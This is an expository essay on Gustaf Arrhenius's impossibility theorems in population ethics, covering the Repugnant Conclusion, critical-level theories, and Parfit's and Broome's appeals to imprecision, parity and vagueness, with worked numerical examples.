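# Gustaf Arrhenius on vagueness, imprecision and incomparability in population ethics

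## The Repugnant Conclusion, the impossibility theorems and the ways to loosen comparison

Gustaf Arrhenius is a philosopher at Stockholm University and directs the Institute for Futures Studies, also in Stockholm. He is best known for a series of theorems in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will live and how well.

The impossibility theorems concern population axiologies, theories that rank populations as better or worse when the number of people and their welfare can both vary. Arrhenius proves that no such theory can meet all of a handful of conditions that each seem undeniable. Some philosophers answer that he demands too much comparability. They suggest that some populations may be neither better nor worse than one another, nor equally good. Others may be only roughly comparable, or the standard for ranking them may be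 vague. Arrhenius tests such answers in *Population Ethics and Different-Number-Based Imprecision* (2016), *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2022) and, with H. Orri Stefánsson, *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* (2024). He criticizes these answers, though he grants that some incomparability between populations is plausible.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

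Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) opened up population ethics, gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that for any population of excellent lives there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. A welfare level is how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. It is positive if the life is worth living and negative if the life is worse than a neutral one. Lives barely worth living therefore have slightly positive welfare. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit recalls his old suggestion that the only good things in such lives might be muzak and potatoes.

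The quickest way to reach the Repugnant Conclusion is to add up welfare. If a neutral life is at level 0, ten billion people at level 100 have a total welfare of 1 trillion, while 501 billion people at level 2 have a total of 1.002 trillion. Total utilitarianism ranks populations as better the larger their total welfare, so it ranks the second population above the first.

The Repugnant Conclusion remains a problem even if we drop total utilitarianism. The comparison holds "other things being equal", meaning that the two populations are roughly alike in liberty, fairness and whatever else might matter. As Arrhenius points out, this makes the conclusion a problem for every moral theory on which welfare counts for something when nothing else is at stake. One can also derive it from three assumptions, without adding up welfare.

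The main assumption is Quantity, which is that for any number of people at a positive welfare level, and any slightly lower level that is still positive, some larger number of people at the lower level would be better. The next, Finite Fine-grainedness, is that one can get from any welfare level to any other in a finite number of slight steps, where a slight step might be a minor pain or the loss of a minute or two of life. The last is that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

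Suppose, for the sake of numbers, that a drop of one level is slight and that doubling the population always makes up for it.

| Steps taken | Welfare level | Population, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 99 | 2 |
| 2 | 98 | 4 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 50 | about 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 98 | 2 | about 3.2 × 10^29 |

Each population is better than the one before it. After 98 steps everyone is at level 2, and there are 2^98 times as many people as at the start. By transitivity, the last population is better than the first. The same argument applies to any first population whose members have excellent lives, so the Repugnant Conclusion follows.

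The argument also doesn't depend on doubling the population at each step. A total utilitarian would accept the first step with only about one per cent more people. Someone who cares more about quality could require a thousand times as many people at every step, and the last population would still be finite, at 10^294 times the size of the first. If a drop of one level seems too large to count as slight, one can divide each level into a hundred and take 9,800 steps. To stop the argument by rejecting Quantity, one has to hold that at some step no number of extra people could make up for a slight loss. Some also doubt Finite Fine-grainedness, including Carlson (2015) in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, but Arrhenius finds its intuitive force hard to deny.

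Quantity can be weaker than this. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (2016), Thomas assumes only that the larger population at each step is at least as good as the smaller one. He gets "better" from a second condition, Egalitarian Dominance, under which one population is better than another of the same size if everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second. If the sequence runs down to level 2 and everyone is then raised to level 3, the resulting population is better than the one at level 2, and so better than the excellent population at the top, even though lives at level 3 are still barely worth living. This result is the first of the six theorems.

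### The sixth theorem

Many readers will readily give up Quantity, and a few philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. The later theorems are harder to escape in either way. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) drops Quantity and targets what he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is worse than the Repugnant Conclusion. It says that for any population of excellent lives and any number of people in terrible suffering, some population made up of those sufferers and people whose lives are barely worth living is better than the excellent one. A philosopher who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can still reject this, for instance on the grounds that suffering weighs more than happiness.

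The theorem is that no population axiology satisfies all of the following adequacy conditions (requirements that any acceptable axiology is supposed to meet). Arrhenius later numbered it as his sixth impossibility theorem, and Carlson reports that Arrhenius considers it his strongest.

- Egalitarian Dominance: a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.
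- General Non-Extreme Priority: lifting enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent lives is at least as good as giving one person a slight gain.
- Non-Elitism: raising enough worse-off people to a given level makes up for one better-off person's slight fall to that same level.
- Weak Non-Sadism: for some number of lives at some negative level, adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding those bad lives.
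- Weak Quality Addition: whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives plus any number of lives barely worth living.

Thomas found a mistake in the proof and repaired it by slightly strengthening Weak Quality Addition. In the stronger version, one must settle how many terrible lives there are, and how terrible they are, before considering who else exists. Thomas doubts that this makes the result much less repugnant, and adds that the difference is not easy to understand.

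Arrhenius (2017), in *Précis Population Ethics*, allows that if there is no way out of the impossibility theorems, they may lead people to moral nihilism, the view that moral questions have no correct answers. He finds that very hard to accept, since it would mean we do nothing wrong if we waste the earth's resources and leave misery behind us. He writes that nihilism is only one of many possible conclusions, and that perhaps we must instead give up some "entrenched and seemingly reasonable ways of thinking" in ethics, though he does not name them. Carlson reads him as inclined to deny that a satisfactory population axiology exists, which is a narrower claim than nihilism. Moberger, in *Impossible Ethics*, argues that the impossibility results support neither scepticism about our moral intuitions nor the denial of objective moral facts.

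Arrhenius planned to give the fullest treatment in a monograph for Oxford University Press, *Population Ethics: The Challenge of Future Generations*. Carlson worked from a draft dated September 2012, and Arrhenius still cited the book as forthcoming in 2022. It does not seem to have appeared. In June 2026, the Institute for Futures Studies' page *Gustaf Arrhenius* listed papers up to 2025 but no monograph. *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* is a separate anthology that he edited with three colleagues.

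### Four ways to loosen comparison

The usual argument that comparisons of value can fail starts from cases like one of Joseph Raz's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells. Someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. But they do not seem exactly equal either, because then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong too. Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases, and each explanation suggests a different reply to Arrhenius.

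The simplest explanation is that the two careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "incommensurable" for cases where neither thing is better and they are not equally good, and "incomparable" for cases where no positive relation of value holds at all. Other writers use the words interchangeably, which doesn't affect the theorems because they depend only on whether one population is at least as good as another.

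Ruth Chang thinks the two careers may be on a par, and that parity is a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang thinks a small difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too, although neither is more creative than the other and they are not equally creative.

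Parfit's relation is imprecise equality. Two things are imprecisely equally good if neither is better than the other, but some third thing could be better than only one of them. His example is Einstein and Bach. It would be odd to call their achievements precisely equal, but comparing them makes sense, since Bach clearly achieved more than many bad scientists did. Chang's *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2016) contrasts her view with his. On the standard picture, things can compare in only three ways, and wherever we can speak of how much better one thing is, units of value could measure the difference. As Chang reads him, Parfit rejects only the claim about units. She rejects both claims and thinks he should too, because what he calls imprecise equality is not a kind of equality.

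Vagueness is the most conservative diagnosis. "Better than" may have borderline cases, just as "bald" has borderline cases that counting hairs does not settle. On this view, the lawyer's career is better than the clarinettist's, worse, or equally good, but it is indeterminate which, because the standard of comparison can be made precise in several admissible ways that rank the careers differently. Parfit insists that imprecision is different from vagueness, since it does not come from vague concepts or ignorance and would remain if we knew all the facts.

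These ideas are useful against a sequence argument because of their effect on transitivity. Arrhenius quotes Parfit's example from the 2014 lecture. Being a writer would not be better for you than being a doctor, and being a doctor would not be better for you than being a slightly less successful writer. If "not better than" were transitive, being a writer would not be better for you than being a slightly less successful writer. But it plainly would be. The comparison between writing and medicine is too rough for the small difference between the two writing careers to affect it, so the doctor's life stands in the same relation to both.

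"Better than" and "at least as good as" remain transitive in all these cases, and only "not better than" does not. If the comparisons are vague, however, the relation that isn't transitive is "not definitely better than". Each sharpening that settles every comparison puts the three careers in a definite order, and "not better than" is transitive within that order.

### Why a gap in the ranking tempts, and why it is not enough

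Completeness is the assumption that of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other. Under completeness, anyone who denies that X is better than Y must accept that Y is at least as good as X, and this makes adequacy conditions hard to reject. For example, to stop the Quantity sequence between levels 60 and 59, you have to hold that some finite number of people at level 60 is at least as good as any number of people at level 59, even trillions of trillions. Few people want to assert that. Without completeness, you can reject Quantity by denying that the larger populations at level 59 are better, without claiming that they are worse or equally good.

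Arrhenius (2000) begins his dissertation, *Future Generations*, with a paradox that can be avoided if the ranking of futures has gaps. The paradox involves three futures. The crowded one holds a vast number of poor lives that are still worth living. The select one holds fewer people, all very well off. The mixed one adds to the select future a vast number of people who are worse off than those in the crowded one. Most of us think the select future is better than the crowded one. The mixed future seems not worse than the select one, since it only adds lives worth living. The crowded future seems not worse than the mixed one, since it has more equality and more welfare, both in total and on average. These three judgements contradict each other only if "not worse than" is transitive. In a ranking with gaps it need not be, so one can hold all three.

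This move does not avoid the theorems, because Arrhenius builds them on "at least as good as". In the 2011 paper he defines a population axiology as a ranking that is transitive but "not necessarily complete", and four of the five conditions require one population to be at least as good as another. If the two populations are incomparable, the condition is violated, just as it would be if the second were better. Parity and imprecise equality also violate it. Parfit himself says that where there is imprecision, "not worse than" does not imply "at least as good as".

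A shorter theorem in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius 1999) makes this easy to see. Arrhenius designed it to leave room for incomparable populations. Its conditions closely resemble the five above, and three of them each guarantee that there is some suitable number of people. In this example, those numbers are 1,000, 1,000 and a million, and lives at levels 1, 2 and 3 are all barely worth living. The example starts with 2,000 excellent lives and one life slightly worse than neutral.

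1. The starting population is at least as good as 1,000 excellent lives and 1,001 lives at level 3, because sparing one person a slightly bad life cannot justify bringing 1,000 people down from excellent lives to level 3.
2. That population is at least as good as 1,002,000 lives at level 3, because adding 1,000 excellent lives is at least as good as adding any number of lives barely worth living.
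3. That population is better than 1,002,000 lives at level 2, by Egalitarian Dominance.
4. That population is at least as good as 2,000 excellent lives and a million lives at level 1, because the gain to the million makes up for the loss to the 2,000.
5. That population is at least as good as the starting population, because adding a million lives worth living is at least as good as adding one life that is not.

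The chain returns to the starting population and includes a "better" step, so that population is better than itself. No step relies on completeness. Anyone who uses a gap to break the chain must place it at a particular link and accept the result. If the gap is at the last link, for example, adding a million people with lives worth living is not at least as good as adding one person whose life is not worth living.

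Vagueness does not avoid the theorem at this level of generality either. Each sharpening is a transitive ranking of populations, so the theorem applies to it, and at least one condition is false on it. It is therefore determinate that we should give up some condition, though it may be indeterminate which one.

A defender of loosened comparison can still weaken Arrhenius's conditions by replacing "at least as good as" with "not worse than" in each. The weakened conditions no longer form a chain. Perhaps they capture all that we were ever sure of, but that depends on the details of the proposal. Arrhenius's objections to particular proposals suggest five questions to ask of any proposal, though he does not list them himself.

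1. Which premise does the proposal deny? "Some populations are incomparable" is not yet an answer, since the theorems allow for that.
2. What makes these populations hard to compare? Other things are equal, so a clash between welfare and liberty, say, cannot be the reason. The difficulty has to come from welfare and numbers themselves.
3. Does the gap close as the numbers grow? If it is unclear whether a benefit to a thousand people outweighs one person's slight loss, it should become clear at some point as the thousand turns into a million or a billion. John Broome calls incomparability "greedy" when it spreads far beyond the cases where it is intuitive.
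4. Do weaker derivations survive? Quantity is only one road to the Repugnant Conclusion, and Arrhenius and Stefánsson offer a sequence that starts from assumptions they find more compelling.
5. What else must one give up? A proposal may block the Repugnant Conclusion and still cost us a principle that we were surer of than we ever were of Quantity, such as the principle that a change which leaves everyone better off is an improvement.

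## Testing incomplete and vague critical levels

Critical-level theories make a good first test because their rules are exact enough to calculate with. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, trace the simplest version to a 1984 paper by the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson. It differs from total utilitarianism in one respect. Before adding up, one subtracts a fixed amount k, the critical level, from the welfare of each life. A population of n lives with welfare u₁, u₂, …, uₙ then has the value

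(u₁ − k) + (u₂ − k) + … + (uₙ − k).

Adding a life above k makes the world better, and adding a life below k makes it worse, even if the life is worth living. With k at 0, the theory is total utilitarianism and implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

Now suppose k is 10. A life at level 1 counts as −9, so a population of such lives has negative value however large it is, and the Repugnant Conclusion no longer follows. But lives worth living now lower the total if they are below level 10. Adding ten people in torment, at level −100, changes the total by 10 × (−110) = −1,100. Adding 1,101 people at level 9 changes it by −1,101, so by this measure it is better to add the people in torment. Arrhenius calls the general result the Very Sadistic Conclusion: for any population of people with negative welfare, however large and however badly off, there is a worse population in which everyone has a life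 worth living.

Lowering k doesn't remove the problem. At k = 2, lives at level 3 count as gains, and enough of them outweigh any number of excellent lives. To prevent every life that is barely worth living from counting as a gain, k has to be fairly high. But then the lives just below k are fairly good, and it is even harder to believe that adding them could be worse than adding lives of torment. John Broome, who defends a theory of this kind in *Weighing Lives* (2004), admits the dilemma. He hopes for a compromise that is intuitively tolerable but sees no guarantee that one exists.

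### A range of critical levels

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996), in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*, suggest that requiring a single critical level is too demanding, and they replace it with an interval of levels. One population is at least as good as another of a different size if its value is at least as great for every critical level k in the interval. If one population has greater value at some levels in the interval and the other has greater value at others, the two are incommensurable. Arrhenius discussed this incomplete version in his dissertation, and in later work he sets out his objections using an interval from 0 to some positive level α.

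Let α be 10, and compare 1,000 lives at level 100 with various numbers of lives at level 1. The excellent population is worth 100,000 if k is 0 and 90,000 if k is 10. Only these two values of k need checking, because the difference in value between two populations changes at a constant rate as k rises.

| Lives at level 1 | Their value at k = 0 | Their value at k = 10 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
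| 50,000 | 50,000 | −450,000 | the excellent population is better |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | −900,000 | the excellent population is better |
| 100,001 | 100,001 | −900,009 | incommensurable |
| 1 million | 1 million | −9 million | incommensurable |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | −9 trillion | incommensurable |

In the second row, the populations tie at k = 0 and the excellent one is better at every other level. Bossert and colleagues point out that such borderline cases depend on whether "better" requires being better at every level or just at least as good at every level, a detail earlier writers often overlooked. Under the stricter requirement, the gap starts one life sooner. Arrhenius's objections don't depend on which requirement is used.

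Each extra life at level 1 adds value if the critical level is below 1 and subtracts value if it is above 1. Adding more of these lives therefore increases the disagreement between critical levels, and even with a trillion of them, the excellent population is still better at nine tenths of the critical levels in the interval.

Arrhenius finds no intuition that fits this pattern. Someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion will think the 1,000 excellent lives better than 100,001 lives at level 1, and better than a trillion too. Someone who accepts it may hesitate at 100,001, but will judge the larger population better once it is large enough. Neither view supports a gap that starts at 100,001 and remains however large the population becomes.

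He turns the first of these reactions into an adequacy condition, Quality, which requires that some perfectly equal population with very high welfare be at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare. One such population is enough to satisfy the condition, even if most populations of excellent lives are worse than some enormous population of poor ones. The incomplete theory still violates Quality, because any population at level 100 is incommensurable with a population more than a hundred times as large at level 1.

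A defender can answer that leaving two populations unranked is less objectionable than ranking them wrongly. The Repugnant Conclusion is that the larger population is better, and the incomplete theory does not imply this. Arrhenius recognizes that the Quality condition requires more than avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. The two conditions are much closer if all populations are comparable, but the defender denies that they are. This reply seems fair as far as it goes. But most people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion do so because they think the population with excellent lives is better, not merely no worse, and the incomplete theory cannot support that judgment.

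The reply is much less convincing when bad lives are involved, as in the earlier example of ten people at −100 and 1,101 people at level 9. At k = 0, adding the first group is worth −1,000 and adding the second is worth 9,909. At k = 10, the figures are −1,100 and −1,101. Adding the decent lives is better at every critical level up to about 9.999, but the theory counts it as better only if this holds across the whole interval, so the two additions are incommensurable.

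The example also shows that the theory violates Weak Non-Sadism, the condition from the sixth theorem that there is some group of bad lives such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding that group. However much suffering we choose, adding enough lives at level 9 instead produces a gap. If a billion people are at level −1,000, just over 1.01 trillion lives at level 9 are enough. Arrhenius objects that the hellish lives are clearly worse than the good ones, not incommensurable with them.

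A gap also looks more serious when someone has to choose. Blackorby and colleagues propose ruling out every option that is worse than some other available option. Neither of our two additions is worse than the other, so the theory does not rule out adding the ten people in torment.

Blackorby and colleagues also describe a difficulty with choices made in stages. Suppose you can settle now for 1,000 lives at level 100, or go on to a second choice between a million lives at level 1 and 1,000 lives at level 99. You may go on, since the million lives are incommensurable with the 1,000 at level 100. You may then pick the 1,000 lives at level 99, since these are incommensurable with the million. You end up with a population plainly worse than the one you passed up. They conclude that one has to keep rejected options in mind. In some cases one can avoid the difficulty by following a single critical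 level throughout, but anyone who follows level 10 will add the people in torment.

### Where such a gap could come from

The theory's supporters need a welfare-based explanation of why these populations are incommensurable at all. Arrhenius considers three possible sources.

One could deny that different people's welfare is comparable, but this would produce far too many gaps. It also leads to impossibility theorems of the kind Kenneth Arrow proved about combining individual preferences. In any case, Blackorby and his colleagues can't deny comparability, because their formula adds up the welfare of different people.

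Lives themselves may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. One might have more joy and friendship, for example, and the other more important achievements. Two populations of the same size would then be incommensurable if one consisted of the first kind of life and the other of the second. Arrhenius finds this plausible, and his adequacy conditions allow it. The critical-level formula does not, because it assigns every life a number. Even if the formula allowed it, this would account only for incommensurability between lives of roughly similar quality. Nobody thinks that a flourishing life is incommensurable with a hellish one, or an excellent life with one barely worth living.

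The third source is the difficulty of weighing many small gains against a few great losses. Arrhenius doubts that this description fits. If the two populations consist of different future people, nobody gains or loses unless people can gain by being created and lose by not being created. Even if the description does fit, a gap of this kind would close once enough people gained. The gap in the table has a different cause. A life at level 1 counts as a gain on some critical levels but not on others, and adding more such lives does not change that.

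The philosopher Mozaffar Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that a comparison can be rough even when only one value is involved. A poet and a novelist both achieve something, but their achievements are of different kinds. He suggests that comparing a world in which someone exists with a world in which that person doesn't is complex in a similar way. On the version of this view that treats parity as rough equality, however, any significant improvement to one side makes that side better. It is hard to see how rough equality could support a gap that survives adding a trillion people.

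Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, explains the gap by permissible preferences. Two worlds are on a par if one may prefer either to the other, and people may reasonably set the threshold for welcoming a new life at different points in the range. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, objects that this redescribes the gap without explaining why different thresholds are permissible. In Nebel's view, two things are on a par only if each is good in a different way, and usually only if each is better in some respect. A world with an extra good life, and nobody worse off, is not worse in any respect that a critical-level theory recognizes. Being worse according to some critical level is not a way of being worse, just as being worse in some pundit's opinion is not a way of being a worse president.

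Rabinowicz also suggests, more radically, that the range may consist of lives that are neither better nor worse for the person than never existing. This would supply a welfare-based source that is not on Arrhenius's list. The lives at levels 1 and 9 would then not be worth living after all, though they would not be worth avoiding either. Only lives above the range would be worth living, and adding them is always better than adding bad lives, so Weak Non-Sadism would be satisfied.

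Rabinowicz thinks the new reading also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since the whole range now separates lives worth living from bad ones. Nebel disagrees, and seems to be right. A life just above the range is barely better for the person than not existing, which is what most of us mean by "barely worth living", and on this reading enough such lives would be better than any population of excellent ones. The reading therefore satisfies Weak Non-Sadism but implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

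### Greedy neutrality

Broome's own objection to the range, in *Should We Value Population?* (2005), starts instead from the intuition of neutrality, the common thought that adding a person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad over a wide range of welfare levels. A neutral range requires incommensurability, because "neither good nor bad" can't mean that the worlds with and without the extra person are equally good. If it did, a world with the extra person at level 1 and a world with the same person at level 3 would both be exactly as good as the original, and so as good as each other, although the second is plainly better.

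His objection is that this neutrality is greedy, meaning that a neutral addition can stop a loss from making the world worse. Rabinowicz gives a simple numerical example. Suppose Adam is at level 3 and Eve at level 4. Adding Cain at level 1, which is within the range, does not make the world worse. Lowering Eve to 3 and raising Cain to 3 then improves it, because the same three people have more total welfare and are more equal. The final world is therefore not worse than the first. Yet the only differences between them are that Eve is worse off and a neutral person has been added, and a loss combined with a neutral addition ought to make the world worse.

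If more people are added, even much larger losses need not make the world worse. Suppose Adam and Eve fall from 30 and 40 to 3, and a hundred people come into existence at 3. At k = 1, the original world is worth 68 and the new one 204. At k = 3, the values are 64 and 0. The ranking reverses, so the two worlds are incommensurable. Broome applies the point to global warming, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people and also to change how many people ever live. If there is a neutral range, the change in population could easily make global warming neither good nor bad, despite the deaths. He calls this absurd and concludes that there can be at most one neutral level.

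Rabinowicz answers that "neutral" has two meanings. It can mean that a thing leaves the value of the world exactly as it was, in which case the thing shouldn't be able to cancel a loss. It can also mean that a thing makes the world neither better nor worse, which implies nothing about how it combines with other changes. Only the second meaning fits the original intuition, so we should expect greed once we take neutrality to be incommensurability.

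This is a good defence of the intuition, but it does little to answer Arrhenius. He objects to how far the incommensurability spreads, and his examples don't rely on any view about neutrality. One can accept Rabinowicz's distinction and still find it incredible that ten lives of torment are not worse than 1,101 decent ones. Rabinowicz admits that this may seem implausible, which is why he offers the second reading of the range.

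### A single level that is vague

Broome keeps a single critical level but treats it as vague. Each k between 0 and α is a sharpening of it, one admissible way of making it precise. One population is definitely better than another if its value is greater for every such k. If different sharpenings give different rankings, it is indeterminate which is better.

To argue for this over a range, Broome used to rely on the principle that if it is definitely false that A is better than B, but not definitely false that B is better than A, then B is better than A. A range with blurred edges violates this principle, because adding a life near the upper edge is definitely not worse than adding nobody, but it is unclear whether it is better. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome now accepts that the principle has counterexamples, though he thinks it may hold in common cases. He still argues on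 other grounds that incommensurability is nothing more than vagueness.

The arithmetic is the same whoever is right about that, but "incommensurable" in the table above becomes "indeterminate". It is indeterminate whether a trillion lives at level 1 are better than 1,000 excellent ones, and whether adding ten people in torment is better than adding 1,101 people at level 9. Arrhenius objects that we can be confident about the second comparison, since we think adding the decent lives is definitely better.

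Broome recognizes that the greediness remains as well. He replies that he never meant vagueness as an interpretation of neutrality, so it need not behave as neutrality should. That protects him from the charge he brought against the range, but the practical consequence he called absurd has hardly changed, since it may now be indeterminate whether global warming is bad. Broome had already said in *Cost-benefit analysis and population* (2000) that a single but very vague level has "incredible implications" for the subject.

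In one way vagueness is worse than a range, because a supporter of the range can at least deny both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Very Sadistic Conclusion. At the sharpening where k is 0, the Repugnant Conclusion is true. At every sharpening above 0, some lives worth living count as losses, so the Very Sadistic Conclusion is true. Since one or the other is true on every sharpening, it is definitely true that the correct ranking of populations is either repugnant or very sadistic, although there is no fact about which.

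## Testing Parfit's imprecision: Arrhenius's replies of 2016 and 2022

Unlike critical-level theorists, Parfit holds that every life worth living makes the world better, and he denies that additional lives add less and less value. He tries to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by arguing that many populations are only imprecisely comparable. He gave two explanations of this imprecision, moving from the first to the second in response to Arrhenius's criticism.

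### From population size to conflicting values

In July 2014 Parfit spoke on the problem at a conference in Oxford, using notes titled *How we can avoid the repugnant conclusion*. That October he lectured in Stockholm at a symposium to mark his Rolf Schock Prize in Logic and Philosophy. Rabinowicz (2016) records in *Derek Parfit’s Contributions to Philosophy* that the other speakers were Arrhenius, Ruth Chang, Ingmar Persson and Larry Temkin.

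In the lecture, Parfit said that when two possible worlds contain different numbers of people, "this fact makes these worlds less precisely comparable". Arrhenius calls this Different-Number-Based Imprecision. It applies to every step of the Quantity sequence, since each step adds people. But several conditions in the impossibility theorems, including Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority, compare populations of the same size, so it cannot make those comparisons imprecise. Arrhenius also thought that imprecision was much more likely to come from weighing different values against each other, and he urged Parfit to adopt that view instead.

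The journal *Theoria* planned to publish both men's talks in one issue in 2016. Arrhenius's paper, which clarifies Parfit's original proposal and asks whether it helps with the paradoxes, appeared unaltered. Parfit changed his own paper at the last minute and adopted the kind of view that Arrhenius had recommended, so Arrhenius's published paper criticized a position that Parfit no longer held. Parfit later told him that the criticism had forced the change. Arrhenius answered the new version in 2022, after Parfit's death.

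He calls the new version Conflict-of-Value Imprecision. The conflict is between the quality of people's lives and the quantity of welfare. Parfit uses "quality" to mean how good the best things in a life are, so a short life can have higher quality than a long one and still contain less welfare. In his example, people at level 200 have art, science, deep love and moral goodness, and people at level 2 have none of these. As Arrhenius reads him, such differences affect the value of a world beyond their effect on each person's welfare.

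### How imprecise equality blocks the Quantity sequence

Parfit calls his position the Imprecisionist Lexical View. One kind of life is lexically better than another if some number of lives of the first kind is better than any number of the second, even though each life of the second kind adds value that never diminishes. Parfit thinks excellent lives are lexically better than lives that are barely worth living.

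If all comparisons are precise, this view faces the same difficulty as rejecting Quantity under completeness. Fanciullo explains in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* that lives at some level must then be lexically better than lives just below it. Otherwise, for any number of people at level 100, some number of people at level 99 would be at least as good, and so on down to level 2.

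Imprecision removes the need for such a break, because "not better than" is no longer transitive. Parfit illustrates this with people who stop developing at different ages. The best adult lives are not lexically better than the best lives of people who stop at 12, which are not lexically better than those of people who stop at 11, and so on down to the age of 1. He can still hold that the best adult lives are lexically better than those of people who never develop beyond infancy.

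Parfit treats the Quantity sequence in the same way. He denies that any population at level 99, however large, is better than the original population at level 100. The two are at most imprecisely equally good, and the same is true at each later step. Nothing then follows about how the first population compares with the last, so Parfit can say that the first is better. Arrhenius accepts that this might work if the best things in life disappear as the levels fall.

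However, the Repugnant Conclusion would still follow if a large enough increase in numbers made the next population better at every step. To block it, the two populations at some step must remain imprecisely equal even if we add trillions of people to the next one. In *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument*, Rabinowicz (2022) calls such incommensurability "persistent" and admits that it is highly atypical. He thinks permissible preferences can explain both it and the neutral range. Arrhenius and Stefánsson object instead that Parfit's notion of imprecise equality lacks structure, and they regard a later version with degrees as an improvement.

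Parfit says that an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion. He doesn't claim that rejecting Quantity is attractive in itself. He also distrusts arguments that direct our attention to one small step at a time. He suspects that we overlook the combined loss of quality, just as people overlook how their acts together overheat the atmosphere because the effect of each act seems too small to matter.

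### The argument from Raised A Plus

This defence is harder to use against arguments that derive Quantity from other principles. The two principles that Arrhenius uses are these:

- Dominance Addition: a population becomes better if everyone in it becomes better off and extra people with lives worth living are added.
- Inequality Aversion: for any number of people at a high level, there is some larger number at a low level such that it would be better if all of them were at a given level in between.

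Inequality Aversion is weaker than its name suggests. A theory can satisfy it and still require a hundred people to rise from level 0 to level 10 to make up for one person's fall from 20 to 10. It mainly rules out theories that give the best off absolute priority, such as one that tells us to maximize the welfare of whoever is best off.

Parfit discusses two arguments of this form. He starts with N people and then adds a million times as many. In the table, N is 1,000, so the second group has a billion people.

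| World | Welfare level of the first 1,000 | Welfare level of the other billion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | they do not exist |
| Alpha | 200 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 2 |
| Raised A Plus | 101 | 95 |
| B | 99 | 99 |

The premises of what Parfit calls the Up Down Argument are that Alpha is better than A, and that Y is better than Alpha because the same people have more welfare in total and share it equally. It follows that Y is better than A, which is a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit accepts the first premise but denies the second. He thinks Y is simply worse than Alpha, because art, science and love have vanished and the best lives have fallen from level 200 to level 2, so he doesn't need to appeal to imprecision here.

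The other argument has no such fall. Raised A Plus seems better than A, since the first 1,000 people are better off and everyone else has a life nearly as good. B seems better than Raised A Plus, since 1,000 people lose two levels each while a billion gain four. So B is better than A. We can start again from B, raise everyone to 100, add a larger group at 94, and equalize at 98. If each round lowers the common level by one, everyone is at level 2 after 98 rounds. Near the bottom, the newcomers have to start closer to the others so that their lives are still worth living. Arrhenius calls this the Sequential Dominance Addition Paradox.

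Raised A Plus and B contain the same number of people, so Different-Number-Based Imprecision does not apply to the step between them. Calling the step from A to Raised A Plus imprecise because the numbers differ would not help either. One would then have to deny that it is better for everyone to gain and others to have very good lives too, and Parfit thinks nobody could defensibly deny this.

Parfit therefore rejects the step to B, as his revised account of imprecision allows. B is better in utilitarian and egalitarian terms but worse in quality, because the best things in people's lives are worse. Given this conflict, he claims that B and Raised A Plus are imprecisely equally good. He calls this claim (K) and concedes that it is not plausible in itself, since the best lives fall only from 101 to 99. But he accepts it because he finds it much harder to believe that a vast population of lives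 barely worth living could be better than a population of excellent ones.

Arrhenius replies that Parfit has compared (K) only with the Repugnant Conclusion and would have to compare it with the other alternatives too. Even if (K) is less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion, some other way of avoiding that conclusion may be less implausible still. For instance, one could reject Dominance Addition on the ground that it can bring great inequality into a perfectly equal population. Arrhenius considers some of the reasons for rejecting Dominance Addition quite good.

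The analogy with the atmosphere also seems weaker here. Each polluting act does a little harm, and we go wrong by ignoring it. The step to B involves a small loss for 1,000 people, but the argument is that a larger gain for each of a billion people outweighs this loss, not that we can ignore it.

### Is there a conflict of values?

Arrhenius's main objection is that (K) lacks the conflict it depends on. The best things in life get slightly worse for the 1,000 people whose welfare falls from 101 to 99. But they may get better for the billion whose welfare rises from 95 to 99, and this may be why it rises. If so, the best things in life increase both in total and on average, and quality favours B, as welfare and equality do.

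To restore the conflict, Parfit could say that the quality of the best lives matters, however few people live them. A perfectionist might well believe that a world is worse in one way when its best achievements decline, even if everyone else achieves more. But Parfit also writes that caring about the quality of life does not make us elitists, who care most about the best off. If a slight decline for one person in a million can prevent B from being better, it is hard to see how he can avoid giving the best lives special importance.

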